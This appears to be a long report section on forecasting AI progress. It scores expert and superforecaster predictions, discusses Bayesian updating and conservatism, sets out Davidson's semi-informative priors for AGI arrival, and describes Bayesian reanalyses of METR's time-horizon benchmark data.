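The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, had a different problem with wording. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute first presented the answers as probabilities of each scenario, a mistake that a reader described in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025). For example, someone who is sure that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate" thinks "rapid" has no chance of being the majority's choice. The institute later corrected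 its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the results.

### The scored record on AI

Forecasts about distant milestones can't be scored yet, but many shorter-range ones can. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four questions about AI.

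| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would give 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. But all four depended on whether language models would improve unexpectedly fast. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

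The same tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts in each field expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

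Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. A forecaster should therefore compare any expert prior with a simple extrapolation before paying for the experts.

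#### One-year forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports more favorable results. It covers a survey by the AI Digest, an educational website, in which 421 forecasters predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
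| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualized | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good. Two were close, one was too high and two were too low. But the forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this later were just as accurate about 2025, so the results don't favor either group's long-term view.

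The FrontierMath forecast was also less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast made before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, and people who answered later gave much higher figures.

Revenue was almost twice the forecast. The forecast was too low partly because its baseline used an outdated figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the correct baseline was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected baseline would have given only $19 billion.

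#### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP panelists' forecasts have become outdated more quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. The survey asked panelists to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

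In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts from several groups in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as was the AI 2027 scenario. Actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast as that scenario predicted. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

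Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had not expected AI to solve a major one until about 2054. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

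Scoring forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates how much experts underestimate progress. A forecast of three hours by December is clearly too low once a model passes three hours, but nobody can show that a forecast of twenty hours is too high until December ends. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it wasn't yet a miss in October. The benchmark results from the 2025 survey avoid this problem by comparing forecasts with end-of-year scores, and they show much less bias.

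Looking back on 2025, Ajeya Cotra found that nearly all of her benchmark forecasts had been too high and that her $17 billion revenue forecast had been far too low. In January she forecast a 24-hour time horizon at 50% success, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40, according to Planned Obsolescence. Within weeks she replaced that forecast with a guess of over 100 hours, far outside the earlier range (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026). A correction based on her 2025 benchmark record would have lowered the January forecast and made it worse.

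### Whether to shift the prior

Kahneman and Tversky advised correcting a forecast using the record of similar forecasts. If experts have usually underestimated AI progress, it seems reasonable to shift their next estimate upward. The size of the shift depends on how much independent evidence of the bias there is.

Suppose experts have made ten forecasts of AI capabilities, and the results were on average half a doubling higher than forecast, with a standard deviation of one doubling. Before seeing this record, the forecaster thought the experts' bias was probably near zero, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. If the ten errors are independent, the precision formula gives a shift of 0.36 doublings, which raises the next forecast by 28%.

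But forecasts of AI made at the same time tend to miss together. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n of them tell the forecaster as much about the average error as this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 1.8 independent forecasts (n_eff = 1.8). The justified shift falls to 0.16 doublings, which raises the forecast by 11%. A thousand forecasts with the same correlation would carry about as much information as two independent ones.

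Calleo finds the same problem in Cooke's method. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 calibration questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations where the standard test ignored the correlation, it rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the 5% it should have. If all the questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, they can carry at most as much information as about 15 independent questions, however many are asked.

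This could make a large difference to the two experts who answered ten questions each. The second expert's four misses might all have come from one surprise, such as the arrival of reasoning models. If the ten questions carry only as much information as five, T is half as large. The first expert's calibration score then rises from 0.68 to 0.86 and the second's from 0.008 to 0.12, so the first gets 7 times the second's weight instead of 83 times.

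Experts also learn from their mistakes. Todd attributes his early errors to placing his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one since 2024, and to misreading how benchmark scores rise. He corrected both by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate. Adjusting his later forecasts for these errors would therefore correct them twice. Superforecasters expected less from AI than experts did in 2022, but by 2026 they expected more on at least one LEAP question. They forecast that models would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the date experts forecast.

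An upward correction to forecasts is easiest to defend for company revenue, which the 2025 survey, Cotra and the superforecasters all underestimated. For benchmarks, the record better supports a wider distribution, with more probability on fast progress, than a fixed upward correction. The support for correcting arrival dates is weaker still. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks, so knowing who had been right about benchmarks didn't help to decide whose long-term view to adopt.

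### People who revise too little

Laboratory experiments can measure revision exactly because the researcher knows the right answer. In *Conservatism in a Simple Probability Inference Task* (1966), Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards used bags of poker chips. Participants knew how many bags held mostly red chips and how many mostly blue. They saw a series of chips from one bag and repeatedly estimated which kind it was.

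In experiments by Phillips and Edwards, participants revised their probability estimates as they saw chips drawn. They usually moved in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern that Edwards called conservatism. The bias didn't depend on the starting probabilities, and it was less severe when each chip was weaker evidence. Phillips and Edwards also varied how they paid participants and how they asked for the estimates. Payment helped participants learn but didn't remove the bias.

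In an example that Edwards described two years later, one bag of chips is 70% red and the other is 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, replacing each one, and eight are red and four are blue. The four extra red chips give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the probability that the bag is mostly red is 97%. Most people estimate between 70% and 80%.

A simple way to describe the error is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power c:

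posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ᶜ

Updating by Bayes' rule gives c = 1. Someone who answers 75% has a c of 0.32, so it takes about three chips to move that person as far as one should. Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to revise their opinions as much as one observation warranted. He proposed that people judge the strength of each piece of evidence and a computer combine their judgments.

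These results don't show that AI experts revise too little, because everyone in the experiment knew the contents of the bags and that each draw was independent. If the draws had shared an error, as benchmark results often do, moving a third of the way in log odds might have been right. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked the same people to forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale in which electricity is an 8. Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Nobody knows the correct likelihoods for nine months of AI news, so we can't infer c from these revisions.

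### Frequent small revisions

Forecasting tournaments can show which revision habits are associated with accuracy. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analyzed a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. Participants could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed. The researchers measured how often each person revised, how large the revisions were, and how often the person confirmed an earlier forecast.

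The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Less accurate ones tended to confirm their first forecasts or to make rare, large changes. For example, an accurate forecaster might go from 40% to 44% to 49% over a month, while a less accurate one might stay at 40% all month and then jump to 70%.

Forecasters who revised in small steps did better mainly because their initial forecasts were better and needed less correction. Frequent revisers looked at more information and improved over time. Small steps were therefore partly a sign of a good prior, and they do not suit every revision, since a forecaster with a bad prior would stay wrong for longer by copying them. Some tournament participants were randomly assigned training in probability. The training improved accuracy, and smaller revisions accounted for part of the effect.

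Geopolitical questions often concern whether something will change within a few months, and usually nothing does. A large revision is more often justified when one result can contradict a whole forecast, as o3's FrontierMath score did. The better lesson for AI forecasters is probably to update often, because checking each new result makes it less likely that they will have to account for a year of evidence all at once.

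### Testing revisions before the outcome is known

If a forecaster's revisions follow Bayes' rule, nobody should be able to predict their direction from what the forecaster already knows. Someone who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derive a test from this. For a series of probabilities p₀, p₁, …, p_T for the same event, a rational forecaster has:

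E[Σ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

The left side is the expected movement, the sum of squared changes in probability. The right side is the expected fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, then, a forecaster's probabilities should move only as much as their uncertainty falls.

Suppose a forecaster gives a project a 50% chance of meeting its deadline, and a progress report is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 20%. Either way, the movement (the squared change in the forecast) is 0.3² = 0.09. The uncertainty (the probability of meeting the deadline times the probability of missing it) falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. If the forecast rose to 80%, there is an 80% chance that the project meets the deadline, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the movement, and a 20% chance that it misses, which adds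 0.8² = 0.64. The expected addition is 0.16, equal to the remaining uncertainty.

The test can reveal problems years before the event because it compares how much a forecast has moved with how much certainty has been gained so far. The table shows three forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown.

| Series of forecasts | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 80%, 50%, 80%, 50% | 0.36 | 0 |
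| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The forecaster who swings back and forth moves a lot without becoming more certain, which suggests overreaction to noise. The one who climbs steadily to 90% becomes much more certain with little movement, which suggests underreaction, since the early evidence may have justified a larger immediate step. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to individual forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and found too much movement, the opposite of what the poker chip experiments would suggest. People may react too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence, which would fit Phillips and Edwards's finding that people were less conservative when each chip provided weaker evidence.

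A single series is weak evidence, however, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose a rational forecaster starts at 50% and moves up or down by ten points, with equal probability, after each of four reports. The movement is always 0.04, and the average fall in uncertainty is also 0.04. But one series in eight ends at 10% or 90%, where uncertainty has fallen by 0.16, and so looks like a clear case of underreaction. For one series, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the movement. With 100 independent series, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.005, small enough to detect a moderate bias.

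If Cotra's January percentiles came from a bell curve in doublings, they implied about a 1% chance of a time horizon above 100 hours. A few weeks later, Cotra put that chance at 50% or more. The squared change is about 0.24, while the initial uncertainty was only 0.01. A sound 1% forecast should reach 50% no more than one time in fifty, because otherwise the event would happen more than 1% of the time. The January range was therefore probably too narrow. But people noticed this forecast because it changed so much. A fair test would also include Cotra's 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, which ended up where it started.

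The equality applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as a milestone before 2030, and not to a median arrival year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that almost everyone in its collection who revised their timeline in 2025 moved it later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The forecasters were all reacting to the same news, which makes each run look like a predictable drift. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered LEAP's question about society twice would also have been reacting to the same news, so their 264 series would give the test far fewer than 264 independent surprises.

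## Estimates of AI arrival dates from the history of technology

The experts and superforecasters in the previous section all knew something about the state of AI when they made their forecasts. A forecaster can instead ask how long other ambitious technologies took to develop. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

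Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that began the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson's central estimate was that, at the end of 2020, this person should give AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. He meant this as a prior for others to revise with the evidence he had left out.

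### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the observed frequency is 100%. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and considered every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a beta prior equivalent to adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record, so the chance of another sunrise is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

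For AGI, each trial is a year of research, and every trial so far has failed. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of sixteen more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected this estimate because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials. By 2020 the length of a trial hardly matters, but the estimate is still too high because it started too high. Giving a month-old building even odds of standing for another month is a similar mistake, because it ignores how long buildings usually last.

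### The chance of success on the next trial

Davidson kept Laplace's trials but let the forecaster choose the prior. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, is the number of imagined successes in the prior, and it controls how far each failure lowers the estimate. If v of the imagined trials succeeded and the success rate was f, there were v/f imagined trials in all. After n real failures, there are still v successes, now out of v/f + n trials:

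chance of success on the next trial = v / (v/f + n) = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1.

Suppose the first-trial probability, f, is 1/100 and a century of research fails to produce AI. The estimate for the next year falls to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson found the change too large with v = 0.1 and too small with v = 10, and preferred values from 0.5 to 1. Setting v to 1 also makes f easy to interpret, since an f of 1/300 then gives even odds of success within 299 years.

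With f = 1/300, v = 1 and 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials simplifies to:

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

The chance of success in the sixteen years to 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 4.2%. The table compares this with the chance under other values of f, and with the chance of success in the first sixteen years of research.

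| First-trial probability | First sixteen years | Sixteen years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

In this model, researchers' long failure to build AGI, which people sometimes cite as evidence that it must be far off, mainly lowers the estimates of optimists. It cuts Laplace's estimate by almost four fifths but barely changes the estimate of someone who started at 1/1000. A forecaster who gave 1.5% in 2020 must already have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years.

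### Choosing the first-trial probability

Everything now depends on f, and Davidson looked for it in four reference classes.

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 25% chance of success in 100 years (conservative) or 50% in 50 years (optimistic) | 1/300 or 1/50 |
| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 likely to arrive per decade on average | Below 1/100 |
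| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Share of open conjectures that mathematicians solve each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. It contained 11 achievements, from fields such as physics, medicine and transport, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies an f of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list includes only successes, just as the road and IT classes left out unfinished projects, and AGI may be harder than most of the achievements listed. His conservative estimate allows for this, but he had no count of failed fields from which to calculate how much to allow.

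The class of transformative technologies is much smaller, with only two cases. If they arrive at random, two arrivals are consistent with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 over the same amount of technological progress (a 95% interval). The upper bound of 1/130 could then be anywhere from about 1/1,100 to 1/36. The mathematical conjectures provide the best data, but Davidson thought them the least relevant because solving a conjecture probably has little in common with building AGI.

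He combined the four classes by judgment and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He called all the arguments fairly weak and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. In a shorter summary for Open Philanthropy, he instead argued that if AGI had at least a 5% chance of arriving in the first 50 years of effort, it has at least a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 and at least a 7% chance by 2100.

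Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) is a helpful illustrated guide to the model, but it gives the best guess for f as 4%, which is actually the chance of AGI by 2036. Entering 4% as f would raise that chance to 15%, so readers who want to try the model are better off taking f from the original report.

### Counting researchers and computing power

AI is probably more likely to arrive in a year when thousands of people work on it than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He set the chance of success per trial so that the results would match the calendar version if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the long-run average for US research. He estimated from the number of published papers that it had actually grown by about 11% a year.

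At that rate, each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 failed trials, and the next sixteen years as about 40 more trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%, twice the estimate based on calendar years. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, so the estimate rises proportionally less than the number of future trials.

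In another version, Davidson counted 1% increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. In 2020 that system was OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. He assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and that the largest training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. He had no record of how much computing power past inventions needed, so he used several rough substitutes, including the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years and the computation in all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. His methods gave chances from 11% to 22%, with an average of 15%. He acknowledged that the biological comparisons were speculative and departed from the spirit of the project.

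For his final estimate, he gave the calendar, researcher and computing versions 30% of the weight each and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reweighted them by how well each had predicted 64 years without AGI, as in model averaging. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

Because of the reweighting, raising f can lower the estimated chance of AGI. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses the calendar version. Raising f from 1/100 to 1/10 then lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.3% to 5.9%. If AGI is possible and f is 1/10, 64 failures are so unlikely that seeing them makes the forecaster 67% sure that AGI is impossible.

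Davidson also reported a range from 1% to 18%. For the low figure, he set f to 1/1000, ignored computing power and assigned a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. For the high figure, he set f to 1/100, relied mostly on researchers and computing power, and mostly started counting failures in about 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. The range shows how much the estimate depends on the inputs, but it has no stated chance of containing the right answer.

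### Objections to the model

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the guide's copy on the forum LessWrong, called the prior useless. The commenter argued that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, so it makes no sense to give that trial a probability or infer anything from it about later ones.

The model doesn't require a real first trial, though, because starting earlier has the same effect as lowering f. Suppose a forecaster counts attempts to automate work from 5000 BC, but gives ancient years less weight because technology advanced more slowly then. By one of Davidson's measures, this adds 139 failures before 1956, so starting in 5000 BC with an f of 1/100 is exactly equivalent to starting in 1956 with an f of 1/239. The length of a trial also makes almost no difference if the forecaster chooses f to match a claim about a longer period, such as a 10%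 chance of success in the first 20 years. A better objection is that choosing f requires judgment.

The choice of classes is open to the same complaint. Davidson's reviewers included Alan Hájek, the philosopher who argued that the reference class problem affects Bayesians too. They suggested several other classes, including ancient ambitions (such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon), hard business problems, and the time from a technology's conception to its realization, such as flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson didn't know what values of f these would give. He replied that several weak arguments can together narrow the range, and that a forecaster should treat each as only suggestive.

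This is a reasonable defense of using history, but it doesn't support a very precise estimate. Tripling f from 1/300 raises the calendar estimate from 4% to 9%, and dividing it by three lowers the estimate to 1.6%. Davidson also hadn't tested the method on past cases, though he proposed listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking whether the method would have given well-calibrated forecasts for them.

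The assumption of a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, since AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson checked how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%, so requiring more achievements moved probability from the early years to later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. A model in which the achievements had to come in order gave similar results. He concluded that other reasonable models would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

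That conclusion holds only if the forecaster knows nothing about how many steps remain. It is also of little use when the chance rises because research itself has changed. The rate for mathematical conjectures, for example, came from a time when people solved them with little help from AI. Todd credits AI with solving hundreds of open problems, so the old rate of 1/170 a year is no longer a good guide even to mathematics.

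### Learning only that it hasn't happened yet

Davidson deliberately made all three versions ignore what AI systems can do, which is their most serious limit. The calendar version uses no evidence about AI except that AGI hasn't arrived, so its estimate for the next year can only fall. That estimate was 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 and 1 in 369 five years later, the same as it would have been without any of the progress in language models and AI agents. Over the same period, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.2% to 2.9%. The other two versions can respond to faster growth in research or computing power.

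Breaking AGI into separate achievements doesn't solve this, because the model treats each one as independent. In Davidson's example, AGI requires a thousand achievements, and 997 are complete. With a first-trial probability of 1/2 for each, the chance of finishing the last three by 2036 is only 0.8%, however easily researchers managed the other 997. Partial pooling would let those successes raise the estimate for the remaining three, but the forecaster would have to judge how similar the achievements are.

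In 2021, the omitted evidence seemed to make AGI less likely in the near term. Davidson thought the best AI systems were too limited to become AGI within a few years, and ruling it out until the end of 2025 lowered his central estimate from 8% to 4.6%. The evidence now makes near-term AGI more likely. In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%, while the calendar version gives about a 0.3% chance that AGI will arrive in 2027.

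The 8% is therefore best read as what a careful forecaster could infer in 2021 from the history of technology and the growth of AI research. A forecaster can still start from history and use Bayes' rule to account for what has happened since. Suppose they begin with the 2.9% estimate and judge AI's recent progress to be ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Their estimate rises to 23%. With a likelihood ratio of 100, it rises to 75%. The ratio is a matter of judgment, so their answer would depend more on how they interpret recent progress than on the history they started from. Davidson advised that his method is less useful when forecasters can measure progress toward a goal and extrapolate it, as they have long done for the number of transistors on a chip.

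## Bayesian models fitted to AI benchmark results

Many forecasters now extrapolate METR's time horizon to predict when AI will reach a milestone. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses it to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. In early 2026, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data found that several growth curves fit the past about equally well but give dates years apart for reaching the same distant horizon.

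### From task results to a time horizon

The tasks in METR's January 2026 test suite are mostly in software, and the longest would take a skilled person almost 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically estimates a task's length by timing about four people and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which suits times that differ by multiples. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

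METR (2026) fits a curve to each AI model's results, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

An AI model's time horizon, h, is the human task time, t, at which its chance of success is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had an h of 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6, so its 80% horizon was about 1.2 hours. Both figures measure how long a person would need for the task, not how long an AI can work independently.

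METR then plots the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. With the January tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the estimated success rate on long tasks. In one check, METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved. METR also found that giving all AI models the same steepness, the limiting case of partial pooling, predicted unseen groups of tasks better than estimating the steepness separately for each model.

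Repeated attempts at a task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, about 60% of AI-task pairs would have the same result on every attempt. The actual figure was 83%.

### Four curves through the same points

METR's method estimates each AI model's horizon first and the trend afterwards. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates everything together, using item response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The statistical model has three parts:

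log-odds of success = aᵢ × (θⱼ − bᵢ)

bᵢ = c + k × log(tᵢ) + εᵢ

θⱼ = g(release dateⱼ) + uⱼ

In the first equation, θⱼ is the ability of AI model j, bᵢ is the difficulty of task i, and aᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

The second equation relates a task's difficulty to the time it takes humans, so the analyst can convert abilities back into hours. The term εᵢ allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. A one-hour task could therefore easily be as hard for an AI as a typical task of 13 minutes, or of nearly five hours.

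In the third equation, g is the growth curve, and uⱼ lets each AI model be better or worse than the curve implies for its release date. The analysis fits four alternative curves. With a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, so its doubling time is constant. With a quadratic curve, the doubling time keeps shrinking. A power law can curve upward or downward, and an S-shaped curve levels off at a ceiling.

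All four curves had a Brier score of about 0.067 on the task results, and estimates of how well they would predict left-out results were also close. Their forecasts differ, however. The table gives the average dates at which each curve reaches two horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Growth curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
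| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

#### Why the good fit is weak evidence

A Brier score of 0.067 is good, but it mostly reflects how well the analyst has estimated each AI model's ability, and is a weak test of the growth curve. Each AI model has its own adjustment, uⱼ, and results on a couple of hundred tasks that the analyst can use to estimate its ability. Once that ability is known, the release date adds almost nothing to a prediction of whether the AI will pass a particular task. Even a poor growth curve could score well, since the adjustments would absorb its errors. A harder test would remove the newest AI models entirely and predict their abilities from the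 older ones, but there would be only a few to predict, and many would come from the same few companies.

Because the curves predicted hundreds of past task results about equally well, updating on those results by Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the curves roughly where the forecaster set them. Suppose a forecaster considers only the steady and accelerating curves and wants the chance of a 125-year horizon before 2031. The steady curve gives almost no chance and the accelerating one about 85%, judging from its interval. Someone who starts with 20% on the accelerating curve gets a forecast of about 17%, and someone who starts with 80% gets about 68%.

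The reanalysis also fitted a "singularity" curve, which reaches infinity on some date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the data had contributed almost nothing to it. A forecaster shown only the posterior might mistake it for a finding.

The power law allowed for growth slower than exponential, but its posterior gave that no support. But the S-shaped curve, which eventually stops growing, fit about as well as the others, so whether the data rule out slower growth depends on which family of curves the analyst allows.

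Whatever the choice of g, the forecast also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of human time far beyond the data, since a 125-year horizon is thousands of times longer than any task in the set. Nguyen and Fithian found that this pattern doesn't hold even within the data. Difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow a straight line, and some future stretch could quite plausibly be unusually flat or steep.

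#### The replies from METR's researchers

One of METR's researchers replied that the reanalysis had left out the earliest data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the steady exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the reanalysis added the older AI models, the curves still couldn't be told apart by fit, but the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth curve handled well. The reanalysis's author thought it was probably better to leave the older models out for that reason. This is defensible, but it also depends on a judgment beyond the data. A forecaster who thinks the kink was a one-off change will discard the early years, while one who expects more kinks will want a statistical model that allows for them.

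The other dispute was about the horizon at 80% success. In the reanalysis, the "typical" horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon is for a task picked at random from those of that length. The two are equal at 50% success. At 80%, hard tasks lower the marginal horizon more than easy ones raise it, and the gap was more than tenfold. According to the reanalysis, METR's 80% figures were about ten times too high because METR had calculated the typical horizon.

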